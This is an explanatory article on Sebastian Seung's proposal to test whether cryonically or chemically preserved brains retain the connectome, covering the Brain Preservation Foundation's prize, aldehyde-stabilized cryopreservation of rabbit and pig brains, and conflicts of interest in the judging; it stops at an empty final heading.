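# Sebastian Seung and the Brain Preservation Foundation: testing whether preserved brains keep the connectome

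## Seung's proposal to look for the connectome in a frozen brain, 2010 to 2012

Sebastian Seung is a neuroscientist at Princeton University who helped found connectomics, the study of complete neural wiring diagrams. In 2007 his laboratory began using artificial neural networks to analyse microscope images of brain tissue. According to Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*, this work led to the wiring diagram of a fly's brain. In 2010, while a professor at MIT, Seung proposed using such diagrams to examine cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. He wanted to know whether a brain stored this way still has its wiring.

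### Neurons, wiring diagrams and ways to preserve a brain

Neurons, the signalling cells of the nervous system, take in information through branches called dendrites and pass it on through another branch, the axon (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). One neuron signals to the next at a junction called a synapse. The connectome is the complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. When Seung made his proposal, researchers had finished only one, that of the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has about 300 neurons and 7,000 connections, and mapping them took more than a dozen years. In *Connectome*, his book for general readers, Seung (2012) put the human connectome at 100 billion times the size of the worm's.

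Synapses are part of a cell's ultrastructure, the detail too fine to see with an ordinary light microscope, so connectomics relies on electron microscopy. A researcher hardens a piece of tissue, cuts it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, photographs each slice and stacks the photographs into a three-dimensional image. In his 2010 talk *I am my connectome*, Seung compared the stack to a colouring book. The researcher colours in the cross-section of a single branch on the first page, then follows that branch through the remaining pages, using a different colour for each neuron. Where two colours touch and one side contains vesicles, the small sacs that hold a neuron's chemical messengers, there is a synapse, and the researcher records which two neurons it joins. The procedure fails wherever a branch breaks off and nobody can tell where it continues.

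How likely such breaks are depends on how the tissue was preserved. Ordinary freezing lets ice form, and ice inside a cell kills it. Fertility clinics avoid this by cooling cells slowly in a cryoprotectant, a chemical that hinders ice, so that water leaves the cells and freezes outside them. This method does not scale up well. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, a litre of blood mostly works after thawing, but a kidney fails. Ice also damages brain tissue mechanically. In *Decompacting Identity*, an essay on frozen brains, Darwin describes advancing fronts of ice that squeeze and shear whatever lies between them.

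Vitrification uses enough cryoprotectant for tissue to cool into a glass-like solid without forming ice crystals. By the time Seung's book was published, the cryobiologist Greg Fahy and his team had vitrified a kidney, rewarmed it and transplanted it into a rabbit, where it worked for weeks. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, had also adopted vitrification for its members.

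Chemical fixation uses an aldehyde, such as glutaraldehyde, to cross-link the proteins of the tissue and lock them in place. Unlike vitrification, which aims to preserve tissue that could live again, fixation ends biological function, and no known technique reverses it. Microscopists still use it every day because it preserves fine structure so well.

### The proposal in the talk and in the book

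Seung gave the talk *I am my connectome* at TEDGlobal in July 2010. He had the audience chant the title, then told them that he wanted them to remember it and that nobody knew whether it was true. The hypothesis is that the connections between neurons store a person's memories, and perhaps personality and intellect as well.

As a test, Seung proposed trying to read a memory from a connectome. His example was a pianist who has learned a Beethoven sonata. According to a theory that goes back to the nineteenth century, the brain stores such a sequence of movements as a chain of synapses, through which each group of neurons sets off the next. In a real brain, the chain would be scrambled among countless other connections, and a computer would have to unscramble it. The resulting order of neurons would be a prediction of the order in which they fire when the pianist recalls the piece. If the prediction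 were correct, it would be the first time anyone had read a memory from a wiring diagram.

Near the end of the talk, Seung turned to cryonics. He remarked that philosophers like to test a hypothesis by its most extreme implication. Anyone who accepts "I am my connectome" must also accept that death is the destruction of the connectome. Cryonics customers hope that a future civilisation will resurrect them. Seung proposed that scientists test this belief by trying to find the connectome of a frozen brain, rather than mocking the customers or siding with them. Damage certainly occurs after death and during freezing. If it has erased the connectome, no future civilisation can recover the memories, and resurrection might succeed "for the body, but not for the mind". If the connectome is still there, it becomes harder to ridicule the customers' hope of resurrection.

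Reading the sonata would help test the hypothesis, while searching the frozen brain assumes the hypothesis is true and examines the state of the tissue. Neither experiment could be done on a whole brain in 2010. The block of mouse brain that Seung showed his audience measured six microns on a side, too small to hold more than fragments of neurons.

He returned to the subject in *Connectome*, in a chapter called "To Freeze or to Pickle?". The chapter opens with Pascal's Wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet at any odds because the reward is infinite. Seung sees the same reasoning in cryonics and calls it Ettinger's Wager, after Robert Ettinger, whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* made the idea famous. If eternal life has infinite value and the probability of revival is above zero, the expected value of Alcor membership is infinite and exceeds the $200,000 Alcor then charged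 to store a body or the $80,000 it charged to store a head. Seung replies that nothing about our universe is truly infinite, so a rational customer has to estimate the probability of revival, and facts about preserved brains would help with that estimate.

Doctors define death as the irreversible loss of function of the whole brain or the brainstem, but what counts as irreversible changes with technology. Seung instead proposed "connectome death", the loss of the information in the brain's wiring. He admitted that this definition was useless in a hospital, because nobody could map the connectome of a living brain, but said he could think of one practical use for it, testing whether cryonics preserves the connectome. He thought the experiment should not use a human brain. Alcor had also vitrified dogs and cats, and he thought some owners might donate a pet's brain to science.

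By the time Alcor receives a body, the brain has gone without oxygen for hours. Electron micrographs of brain tissue a few hours after death show damaged mitochondria (the cell's power supply) and clumped DNA. In the chapter, Seung sets this damage aside because a dead cell's connections can still be traceable. Synapses appear to survive in the published images. He is more concerned about axons and dendrites, which look largely whole in flat cross-sections but have some damaged spots. Only tracing them in three dimensions would show whether those spots are breaks.

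The "pickling" in the title is plastination, which fixes the brain and replaces its water with alcohol and then with resin, leaving a solid plastic block. The block needs no liquid nitrogen, so it would survive even if whoever stored it went bankrupt. In 2012 the method worked only on very small pieces of brain. Seung describes the plans of Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who hoped to have his own brain plastinated. Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation, which had Seung as an adviser, had announced a prize for preserving a large brain with its connectome intact.

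Seung wrote that until somebody ran the test, cryonics was "closer to religion than to science", because it rested on faith in limitless technological progress. He guessed that many Alcor members would rather not see the results. That guess does not fit the conduct of Alcor as an organisation. An article in its magazine, Cryonics (2013), welcomed both the book and Hayworth's foundation and reported that Alcor had tried to donate to the prize.

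### The two-part test and its logic

By July 2012 Seung had joined the two experiments into a single scheme, which he explained to the journalist Evan Goldstein of the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. As Goldstein (2012), in *The Strange Neuroscience of Immortality*, reports it, the test has two parts:

1. Are we our connectomes?
2. Does cryonics or chemical preservation keep the connectome intact?

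If either answer is no, freezing cannot work, and neither can mind uploading, the hypothetical re-creation of a person's mind in a computer from a brain scan. If both answers are yes, immortality is at least plausible. "We can't prove immortality is possible, but we can disprove it," Seung said. He meant that an idea can be discussed scientifically if it can be disproved. Without such a test, the two sides can only trade opinions until someone brings back the dead.

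Seung was right to promise little if the connectome is found intact. The complete connectome of the worm *C. elegans* was published in 1986, but when Seung wrote his book, no one had come close to simulating the worm's whole nervous system. There were no good models of its neurons, and the map did not show which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory. A human connectome could likewise be perfectly preserved without anyone being able to use it.

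The negative half is too strong, because a connectome that is no longer intact may still be recoverable. If a crack in the tissue severs two axons that run side by side, there are only two ways to join the loose ends, and when one axon is thick and the other thin, the correct match is obvious. If the crack severs ten axons that look exactly alike, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to join them, and the image gives no reason to prefer one. Seung draws this distinction in the book, where a tracer can bridge an isolated break and only a cluster of ambiguous breaks amounts to connectome death. The *Chronicle* version loses this distinction by using the word "intact". The test should be whether the original wiring can be inferred, and the appearance of a micrograph does not settle that.

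A "no" to the first question need not rule out preserving memories either. Two brains could have identical wiring, yet a particular synapse might pass a strong signal in one and a weak signal in the other because the number of receptor molecules differs in a way that electron micrographs do not show. If that difference carries part of a memory, the brains' owners are not simply their connectomes, and a preservation method that kept only the wiring would lose the memory. A method that also held the receptors in place would keep it, even though the hypothesis had failed. Hayworth (2018) argues in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* that glutaraldehyde appears to preserve both the molecular and the structural features on which current theories of long-term memory depend. Hayworth advocates the procedure, and his claim needs its own evidence, but Seung's test does not rule it out.

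The problem is that the first question combines two claims. One is that the connectome is sufficient, so preserving it preserves the person. The other is that it is necessary, so the person is lost if it is lost. Disproving cryonics requires only the second claim and a finding that the wiring cannot be recovered. Seung is more careful in the book than in the interview. He conjectures in the book that connectome death implies the loss of a person's memories, and grants that some memories might be lost even if the connectome is perfectly preserved.

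In terms of the wager, if the connectome is necessary, the probability of reviving a person cannot be higher than the probability that the connectome is recoverable. A bad result would lower that limit almost to zero, while a good result would raise it but leave other factors to be estimated, including the cost of revival and the chance that Alcor lasts until then.

### Objections from neuroscience and from cryonics

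Three neuroscientists told Goldstein what they thought of identifying a person with a connectome. Olaf Sporns of Indiana University, who named connectomics in 2005, accepted that connectivity has something to do with personality and behaviour, but added, "I am not my connectome." He said he could not read a complete map of someone's circuits like a book. The excitement reminded him of early genomics, which people had expected to explain who they are. Genomics did not do that, but it became indispensable to biology, and Sporns thought the connectome might become indispensable to neuroscience. The difficulty of reading a connectome is a serious problem for the sonata experiment. It is less serious for preservation, because a connectome may hold information that no one can yet read, and the brain can be stored in the meantime.

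Anthony Movshon of New York University was harsher. More than 25 years after the worm's connectome appeared, he said, neuroscientists had only a faint understanding of its nervous system. Some chemicals produce one response and others the opposite, and the same circuit carries both signals. Movshon held that a brain is the signals that pass along its connections. He had already debated Seung at Columbia University in April 2012. In that debate, according to Hutton's *Brain Brawl*, he cited work by Todd Sacktor suggesting that molecular switches at the synapse, which a wiring diagram would not show, help to maintain memories.

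Seung answers the point about signals by distinguishing a fast-changing conscious self, which is neural activity, from a stable self that holds memories and personality. He compares them to a stream and its bed. Evidence for the distinction comes from operations in which surgeons stop a patient's circulation under deep cooling. Brain activity ceases but long-term memory survives, so it cannot consist of signals alone. Seung largely concedes the point about the worm. Its 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron is a special part, and "You are your connectome" would be "a terrible approximation" for such an animal. Humans have far fewer neuron types than neurons, so he expects the slogan to hold well enough for them once it is amended to "your connectome plus models of neuron types". But if Sacktor's molecules hold information that differs from person to person and leaves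 no trace in the wiring, a list of neuron types will not supply it.

David Eagleman, then at Baylor College of Medicine, made the same point with an analogy. An alien with a perfect street map of Manhattan would still not know how Manhattan works, because it could not see what people do inside the buildings. Each neuron, he argued, is as complicated as a city, with millions of proteins, and a copy of the brain might need the state and position of every one. Seung allows for a similar possibility. He writes that if signalling outside the synapses proves critical to brain function, it might be necessary to reject the hypothesis and simulate the brain at the level of atoms, which no foreseeable computer could do.

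All three objections count against sufficiency. They make passing Seung's test weaker evidence than it sounds, and passing only the second part weaker still. None of them gives a reason to think that memories would survive if the wiring were destroyed, so the test's potential to disprove, which Seung cared about most, is largely unaffected.

From the cryonics side, Aschwin de Wolf, who had written on chemical preservation for Alcor's magazine, praised the book's account of brain and identity in a review, Biostasis' *Connectome* (2012), but disliked its talk of religion. He argued that cryonics is an experimental medical procedure that differs from ordinary medicine in the long gap between stabilising and treating the patient, and that the wish for immortality is not essential to it. If acting without conclusive evidence is religious, he argued, then so is agreeing to a novel treatment. De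 Wolf also denied that cryonics had ever been a pure wager, since Ettinger had based his case on the cryobiology of the day and supporters had since funded much research on vitrification.

De Wolf is right that the definition is too loose to single out cryonics, and Seung's own chapter treats Fahy's experiments with respect. But the research de Wolf cites doesn't answer Seung's question, because a working rabbit kidney is little evidence of whether anyone could trace axons through a human brain that had gone hours without oxygen. De Wolf's better point is that nobody yet knows how much of a damaged connectome a future investigator could infer, perhaps with help from the person's genome, so some uncertainty will remain whatever the microscope shows.

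Seung was at least as cautious as his critics about where this might lead. He told his readers he was "quite confident" that they would die, and that he would too. In *The Age of Connectome*, a Scientific American interview about the book, he said that he did not know whether simulating a brain would ever be possible and that people who work on brain simulation were in many ways out of touch with science. A blogger who watched the Columbia debate noted in *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012) that Seung had pulled back from the larger claims about identity and immortality, and Seung joked that evening that he only wanted to map some connections. Shortly before the book came out, a journalist asked him by email whether resurrection or uploading would ever happen. According to Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release*, he declined to guess because his opinion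 about so distant a future was no more likely to be right than anyone else's. He added that it hardly mattered whether he personally believed in transhumanism, the movement to transform the human species through technology, since transhumanists already regarded him as working for their cause.

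## The Brain Preservation Foundation, its prize and Seung's role, 2010 to 2015

According to Alcor's *Cryonics* (2013), Seung realised what connectomics implied for cryonics during a conversation with Kenneth Hayworth. Hayworth, then a neuroscientist at Harvard and a member of Alcor, had asked Alcor a similar question and had not liked the answer.

### Hayworth's question to Alcor

Hayworth came to neuroscience from engineering. He designed gyroscopes for spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, then left in 2003 for a doctorate at the University of Southern California. When nobody on the faculty wanted his design for an automatic brain slicer, he built one in his garage in six months with $10,000 of his own money. Laboratories already cut tissue with an ultramicrotome, a machine with a diamond blade, but researchers collected the slices by hand and made mistakes. Hayworth's machine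 fixes each slice, as thin as 30 nanometres, to a spool of tape. The design led him to Jeff Lichtman's connectomics laboratory at Harvard, and by 2012 Columbia and MIT had the device too, as Goldstein reports.

Hayworth told Goldstein that before he became very sick or very old, he would have fixative pumped through his blood vessels, which would kill him, and then have his brain embedded in resin. Future scientists would slice the block, image it and run a simulation of his mind, perhaps in a robot body. He predicted that by 2110 mind uploading would be as common as laser eye surgery. In his January 2010 essay *Killed by bad philosophy*, he called preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death".

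Hayworth had belonged to Alcor since the mid-1990s. In a 2016 interview, Ford and Hayworth's *Verifiable brain preservation*, he recalled asking what his brain would look like after the procedure and whether its circuits would survive. He got "hand-wavy answers" and some papers about half-millimetre slices of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. In his *Proposal for a Brain Preservation Technology Prize*, Hayworth praised a 2006 experiment in which Fahy and two colleagues vitrified slices of rat hippocampus at −130 °C and rewarmed them, apparently with their structure and basic function intact. A whole brain is harder to preserve because the cryoprotectant has to arrive through the blood vessels, ice can form wherever it doesn't reach, and uneven cooling can crack the tissue. Nobody had published evidence of good preservation down to the synapse across an entire brain,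 and Hayworth eventually resigned from Alcor over the lack of evidence.

He first tried to interest Peter Diamandis, whose X Prize Foundation runs large technology competitions, but came to think the subject was too controversial for Diamandis's sponsors. So he set up the Brain Preservation Foundation with the futurist John Smart and another colleague, Jacob DiMare. They announced the prize on 12 June 2010 and incorporated the Foundation that August. Its aims were to promote research on preserving whole brains and to make any method that worked widely available. According to The New Atlantis, Smart also wanted people to have a legal right to glutaraldehyde perfusion after death, with priority over a state's right to an autopsy.

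Hayworth aimed the prize at cryonics companies. In an article in Alcor's own magazine, he challenged them, "Demonstrate the quality of your product." Fight Aging! excerpted the article in *The Brain Preservation Technology Prize*.

### The rules of the prize

The competition had two stages. The first called for a whole mouse brain, or that of a similar small mammal, preserved by any technique that worked in a laboratory. The second called for a large brain, such as a pig's, and a surgical procedure fit for a hospital, which trained staff might eventually offer to people for less than $20,000. In both, every neuron's branches and every synapse had to remain intact and traceable by electron microscopy. Under the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010), an entrant had to meet five requirements:

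1. Cut the brain at intervals of one millimetre and image every exposed face, 5 to 10 faces for a mouse and 30 to 50 for a pig. A coarse scan of each whole face would reveal cracks and holes. Sample images at 5 nanometres per pixel had to show unbroken membranes, cell components in their usual places and synapses with visible vesicles.
2. Take at least three blocks from different parts of the brain, each at least 10 microns on a side, and show in three dimensions that every branch and connection inside could be traced.
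3. Do it twice. The entrant could prepare the first brain alone, but a representative of the Foundation had to watch the preparation of the second and take it away for independent imaging.
4. Make a convincing case that the brain could stay in storage for more than 100 years and still pass, for example by exposing a piece to vibration and temperature swings.
5. Publish the method and results in a peer-reviewed journal.

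At the minimum size, the three blocks total three millionths of a cubic millimetre, and each holds only fragments of neurons. Entrants had to show that the wiring was traceable in a few places and that the tissue looked equally good at every millimetre, but they did not have to follow an axon from one side of the brain to the other. This is a reasonable way to catch a large region that the chemicals never reached. A thinner band of damage could still lie between two of the examined faces and sever every axon that crossed it, so the Foundation overstated its case when it called this combination of evidence "irrefutable proof" for the entire brain.

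The first team to complete the small-mammal stage would win a quarter of the purse. The winner of the large-mammal stage would get the rest, or the whole purse if nobody had won the small-mammal stage. Nearly all the money came from a $100,000 pledge by a donor who was anonymous at first. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Thank You for Your Support* later identified him as Saar Wilf, a technology entrepreneur who also sits on the Foundation's advisory board. Smart added $5,000 and Hayworth $1,000. The Foundation expected someone to win both stages within five years, and the offer was to lapse in June 2020 unless the Foundation and its donors extended it.

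Hayworth had originally wanted an independent panel of scientists and doctors to write the tests and judge the results, but in the published rules the Foundation kept the final decision. Peter (2010), in *Brain Preservation Prize*, a post on an investor's blog, praised the criteria for judging preservation quality but found it hard to predict how the judges would apply a few of the others. The storage requirement seems open to that complaint, since the Foundation did not say how much artificial ageing would count as a century of storage.

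The prize put the second part of Seung's test into practice by requiring entrants to prove that the wiring in their preserved brains was recoverable. A brain that failed might still have recoverable wiring, but the entrant would not have shown it.

### Why the prize did not ask for revival

Hayworth did not require revival for the prize because he thought it was out of reach. He told Ford that nobody was close to cooling a dog to storage temperature and having it walk off the table afterwards, and that millions of people would die waiting for that. He also considered revival the wrong test. In his proposal he called a demand for recovery on simple rewarming "much too stringent" because it allows for no help from future technology. He thought a brain had to keep its wiring and enough molecular detail for someone to infer how its neurons and synapses worked.

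This decision opened the competition to glutaraldehyde, which no cryonics company hoping to rewarm a living brain would have chosen. It also made some cryonics supporters suspicious. Fahy told Alcor's 2012 conference that reversibility was the key to suspended animation. He objected that chemical preservation depended on mind uploading, and that "a map of a city is not the city". That is a serious objection for someone who wants to wake up in the same brain, but it does not make revival a better test of the wiring. Although a revived animal that remembered its training would be strong evidence that whatever stores memory had survived, the wiring could also survive in a brain that nobody can revive.

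The structural test may not cover everything a brain must keep to retain memory and identity. In its *Prize Overview*, the Brain Preservation Foundation concedes that neuroscientists do not yet know which molecular features of synapses and cell nuclei are necessary. It promises further prizes if the connectome turns out not to be enough.

### The entrants and the shrunken brain

No cryonics organisation entered. By 2012 the leading contenders were 21st Century Medicine, the Californian cryobiology company where Fahy was chief scientific officer, and Shawn Mikula, a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research in Heidelberg. Hayworth recalled that each expected to win easily and thought the other had no chance.

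The company had been trying to vitrify rabbit kidneys and revive them, so a prize that required only preserved structure looked easier. Mikula wanted to map every connection in a mouse brain and first had to embed the whole brain in plastic. His main obstacle was that osmium tetroxide, which fixes the fats in cells and makes membranes visible under the microscope, soaks only a few hundred microns into tissue. Microscopists usually slice the brain before applying the osmium, but the knife ruins the wiring on both sides of each cut. Mikula immersed the brain whole, and for several years the chemicals did not penetrate properly. In 2015 he published a method for an entire mouse brain, which Fight Aging!'s *Brain Preservation Foundation Prize Update* (2015) reported as the first of its kind.

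Mikula's first brain reached the Foundation in June 2012, and samples of a cryopreserved rabbit brain followed late that year. Hayworth then needed money to image them. In a Foundation fundraising letter, he estimated that imaging for the mouse stage would cost $25,000 to $50,000. The low end was about as much as the winner of that stage would receive. Donors, including the economist Robin Hanson, had given $25,259 by January 2013.

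The rabbit samples came close to the experiment Seung had proposed. 21st Century Medicine had vitrified them with what Hayworth described as probably the best method that cryonics companies use. He reported that the tissue had no ice but had shrunk dramatically. Shrinkage does not necessarily break connections, but Hayworth thought it hid other damage in the micrographs, and the company could not show that the wiring was intact. The samples did not meet the criteria. In an opinion piece, *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, Hayworth wrote that the procedure cryonics organisations had been selling for years had failed to meet "even my minimal expectations".

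The shrinkage occurs because cryoprotectant draws water out of the brain when it cannot cross the blood-brain barrier, the lining of the brain's blood vessels that keeps many substances out. Fahy told the Alcor conference that his company had tried higher pressure, warmer solutions and a mixture without large polymers, all with unsatisfactory results.

Alcor's supporters had seen similar images and liked them better. The Cryonics Archive's *Micrographs of Vitrified Brain* captions 43 pictures of a vitrified rabbit cortex as showing "good structural preservation with dehydration artifacts" and no ice damage. Hayworth said that when he showed neuroscientists the micrographs on Alcor's website, they did not recognise the kind of tissue they were used to. He was recalling this in 2016, without measurements, and by then had a low opinion of Alcor. But 21st Century Medicine's own later work supports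 him on the main point. According to an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, rabbit brains vitrified without fixation kept their overall structure but shrank enough "to distort and obscure neuroanatomical detail".

These brains also had advantages that few cryonics patients have. Chana de Wolf, a cryobiology researcher who spoke at the same conference, reported that when blood stops circulating before the procedure, cryoprotectant flows less well and ice can form. The brain of a person who reaches Alcor hours after death is therefore likely to be preserved less well than the rabbit's.

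### Seung as adviser, judge and speaker

In his 2011 article, Hayworth wrote that he was recruiting scientific advisers and judges who would "give the prize credibility". Seung joined the advisory board before his book appeared. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF Advisory Board*, advisers publicly affirm that brain preservation needs thorough scientific evaluation. Many are "constructive skeptics", and the board includes Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine. Members may leave at any time, and the Foundation notes that advisers and staff do not necessarily share each other's opinions.

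Seung was also a judge, a role with more responsibility than adviser. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Judges* lists only Hayworth and Seung and includes an appeal for more volunteers. It places Seung at Princeton, so it dates from after he left MIT, and he may have become a judge later than he became an adviser. Judges and advisers could not compete, but Seung was the only listed judge who did not run the Foundation. Hayworth had founded the contest he was judging, and he hoped to use a chemical method himself, the kind the Foundation had predicted would probably win.

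In October 2012 Seung spoke at Alcor's fortieth-anniversary conference in Scottsdale, Arizona. The advance programme, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Alcor 40 Conference, October 19th 2012*, billed him as speaking "on testing how well cryopreservation (and alternatives) preserves the connectome". Chana de Wolf summarised the half-hour talk, "Connectomics and Cryonics", for Alcor's magazine. Seung began with the hypothesis that you are your connectome. He presented three-dimensional reconstructions as evidence that chemical fixation preserves brain structure, and asked whether anyone could read memories from such a map. He concluded that a preservation method must keep the connections, including neuron shapes and synapse positions, for anyone to reconstruct a person's identity. He then wondered how well cryonics did this compared with chemical methods.

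De Wolf's summary sounds more certain than anything in Seung's TED talk, but its conclusion still depends on Seung's original hypothesis. Seung and Hayworth then presented the prize together. The discussion afterwards became an argument over whether chemically preserved brains would last and whether the prize was neutral between the two approaches.

### Was Seung an advocate?

Some readers took Seung for a supporter of cryonics and mind uploading. A forum post titled *New book from leading neuroscientist in support of cryonics and mind uploading* welcomed *Connectome* as a sign of transhumanism's "march into the mainstream". Seung had given such readers some reason to think so. He wrote in the book that there is "only one truly interesting problem in science and technology", immortality, and he helped promote the prize to an audience of cryonics customers.

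The Scientific American journalist who emailed Seung before publication had the opposite complaint, that he had not ended his chapter on uploading with "a blanket condemnation". In his reply, Seung declined to make predictions but denied being coy, and said that the book kept to questions that people can discuss scientifically. He wrote that he had compared transhumanism to a religion, and that the journalist was in effect asking whether he belonged to it. He described himself as part of the transhumanists' "vision of manifest destiny, whether I like it or not".

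In its 2010 rules, the Foundation described the prize as a search for "a validated, scientifically sound alternative to death" and asserted an "overwhelming consensus" among scientists that a person's essence lies in the brain's wiring. A month later, Seung told his TED audience that nobody knew whether this was true. He also disagreed with Hayworth about what a successful preservation would prove. In the Huffington Post's *Your Brain on Immortality* (2012), he argued that a connectome is data, while selfhood is a philosophical matter. He said that until science can examine subjective experience, it is "just your word against mine" who would wake up in a resurrected brain.

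According to the same article, Seung and Sporns stayed on the board despite their doubts because Hayworth's obsession had already led to advances in brain imaging and would probably lead to more. Goldstein was paraphrasing several advisers at once, so this is weak evidence of Seung's own motive. Sporns told Goldstein directly that he joined because neuroscience needs better ways to preserve brains.

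## Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation and the prize decisions, 2015 to 2018

At the start of 2015, neither contender for the prize had a method that worked. 21st Century Medicine could keep ice from forming in a brain but could not stop the brain from shrinking, and Shawn Mikula could not get his chemicals into the middle of a mouse brain. Aurelia Song, a recent MIT graduate who published at the time as Robert McIntyre, thought that each had solved half of the problem. Song had volunteered for the Foundation, looking after its website and raising money. As she recalls in Asterisk, she took her idea to 21st Century Medicine, offered to work cheaply and got a place in its laboratory.

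She wanted to fix the brain and then vitrify it. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested this in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and Fahy had tried it on kidneys in 2010, according to Popular Science's *Researchers Have Preserved An Entire Rabbit Brain*. Song and Fahy published their results with whole brains in *Cryobiology* in 2015 and called the method aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC).

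### How the method works

An unfixed brain is hard to vitrify because cryoprotectant is toxic and degrades the tissue if it is loaded slowly, but dehydrates the brain if it is loaded quickly. The brains that 21st Century Medicine had vitrified without fixation shrank to half their original size, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*. Brains can also shrink when cryoprotectant is loaded slowly. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, two unfixed mouse brains that received it gradually ended up at about 45% of normal mass.

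Fixing the brain first removes the time limit. The procedure has six steps:

1. Replace the blood. Tubes in the carotid arteries carry in a solution that displaces the blood, so that it cannot clot, and cools the brain. The animal is still alive.
2. Fix the tissue. A 3% solution of glutaraldehyde follows through the same tubes and kills the animal. It stops nearly all decay within minutes, and after an hour the brain can sit at room temperature for days without significant change.
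3. Get past the blood-brain barrier. Song writes in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that this was the hardest part, because even very long perfusion did not prevent dehydration by itself. The solution therefore includes sodium dodecyl sulphate, a detergent that makes the barrier more permeable.
4. Load the cryoprotectant. The concentration of ethylene glycol, an ingredient of car antifreeze, rises gradually to 65% over about four hours at room temperature.
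5. Vitrify the brain at −135 °C. At 65% ethylene glycol no ice forms however slowly the brain cools, so a large brain needs no special cooling rate. The solid glass also holds membrane lipids and other molecules that glutaraldehyde does not cross-link and that would otherwise drift over the years.
6. Rewarm and examine it. The brain thaws at room temperature in about an hour. A technician slices it, washes out the cryoprotectant, stains the slices with heavy metals and embeds them in resin for electron microscopy.

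Most of these details come from Song's talk *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*; the four-hour loading time comes from Ford and Hayworth. It is not fully clear why fixation protects the brain so well. In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) suggest that it may strengthen membranes, stabilise blood vessels or make cells more permeable to cryoprotectant. John Smart, the Foundation's co-founder, co-wrote the review, so it is not wholly independent.

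Song needed about nine months to make the method work in rabbits and one day to adapt it to pigs, which mainly require more solution and bigger pumps. She compared brains that had gone through the whole procedure with brains that had received only the fixative, glutaraldehyde, and saw little difference. This comparison is a good control for damage from the cryoprotectant and the cold, but it cannot reveal damage from glutaraldehyde, because both sets of brains received it.

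### The rabbit brain and Mikula's mouse brain

In September 2015 Hayworth spent three days at the company's laboratory in Fontana, California. On the 25th he and Michael Shermer watched Song perfuse a live rabbit. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*, Hayworth saw the brain go into storage at −135 °C and come out solid the next day, then watched all the later tissue processing. Song recalls that Hayworth put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he had to leave them. Hayworth then did the final cutting and imaging himself at Janelia, the research campus where he worked.

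The evaluation took four months. Hayworth imaged hundreds of regions in two dimensions and three regions in three dimensions, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*. He made the three-dimensional images with a microscope whose ion beam shaves a few nanometres off the sample between pictures. Song gives the resolution of the prize scans as 8 and 16 nanometres, compared with a typical synapse width of about 100 nanometres. Two of the three-dimensional rabbit images came from the cortex and one from the striatum, deeper in the brain. All three came from the same slice, about halfway through the brain, so the three-dimensional imaging did not cover the front or the back.

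In Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?*, Shermer reports that Hayworth told him the circuitry looked undamaged and its connections were easy to trace. The Brain Preservation Foundation acknowledged minor fixation artefacts in ASC tissue but considered the images close to "textbook normal". Song and Fahy won the small-mammal prize on 29 January 2016, and the Foundation announced the $26,735 award in February. Hayworth, who had examined hundreds of places but not every neuron, said in the announcement, "Every neuron and synapse looks beautifully preserved across the entire brain."

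Mikula had submitted a mouse brain in plastic at the same time. Hayworth disqualified it because of damage in its core. He told Ford that the chemicals had not penetrated properly and had destroyed some large axon tracts there. He thought the brain otherwise looked very good, and that Mikula could have solved the problem with a little more work on the chemistry. The Brain Preservation Foundation said the entry had come "extremely close". The damage was still serious by the standard of the prize, because large tracts connect distant regions, and a map without them would lack much of the wiring.

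### The pig brain

The large-mammal prize took two more years. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* (2018) records that Hayworth watched the pig brain being removed from storage, rewarmed and cut. It does not record that he saw the preservation, which the rules required for one of the two brains. But Song says she preserved both a rabbit and a pig under his supervision during the three-day visit.

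Hayworth looked for ice damage as the brain was cut into hemispheres, then blocks, then slices 100 to 200 microns thick, and saw none. He took slices from four blocks back to Janelia, where he scanned one pseudo-randomly chosen location in each of four slices at 16 nanometres. The synapses looked as good as those in other glutaraldehyde-fixed brains that connectomics laboratories use, and the neurons' branches appeared traceable. Scans of several other regions gave similar results. The most significant defects were "myelin figures", abnormal clumps of lipid inside cells, which are probably a side effect of how the fixative affects fats. Hayworth did not think they interfered much with tracing.

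The four main volumes are each 16 microns wide, 16 high and between 7 and 33 deep. Together they contain about 22,000 cubic microns, or 22 millionths of a cubic millimetre. The rules required at least 10 microns on every side and volumes from three different parts of the brain. The shallowest volume is too thin, and the other three come from only two of the blocks, so the published pig volumes do not clearly satisfy the second requirement. Hayworth's additional scans may have made up for this.

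On 13 March 2018 the Foundation announced that 21st Century Medicine had won again. The award was $80,000, according to the Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*.

### Conflicts of interest

The Foundation had helped fund the experiments it then judged, and the lead researcher was one of its former volunteers. Its president collected and imaged the samples, found the fault that eliminated the rival entry, and sat on the judging panel. Organizers of scientific prizes ordinarily try to keep these roles separate.

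Several safeguards reduce the problem. Song and Fahy had to publish in a peer-reviewed journal, Shermer watched the rabbit procedure, and Hayworth kept the samples under seal. Hayworth had also turned down the same company's earlier entry. Most usefully, the Foundation put its three-dimensional data online, so a sceptical neuroscientist can download a volume and try to trace an axon through it. This is a good check on how Hayworth read the images, though not on where he chose to look. He wrote in *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics* that he wanted other laboratories to repeat the work.

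### What the images could not show

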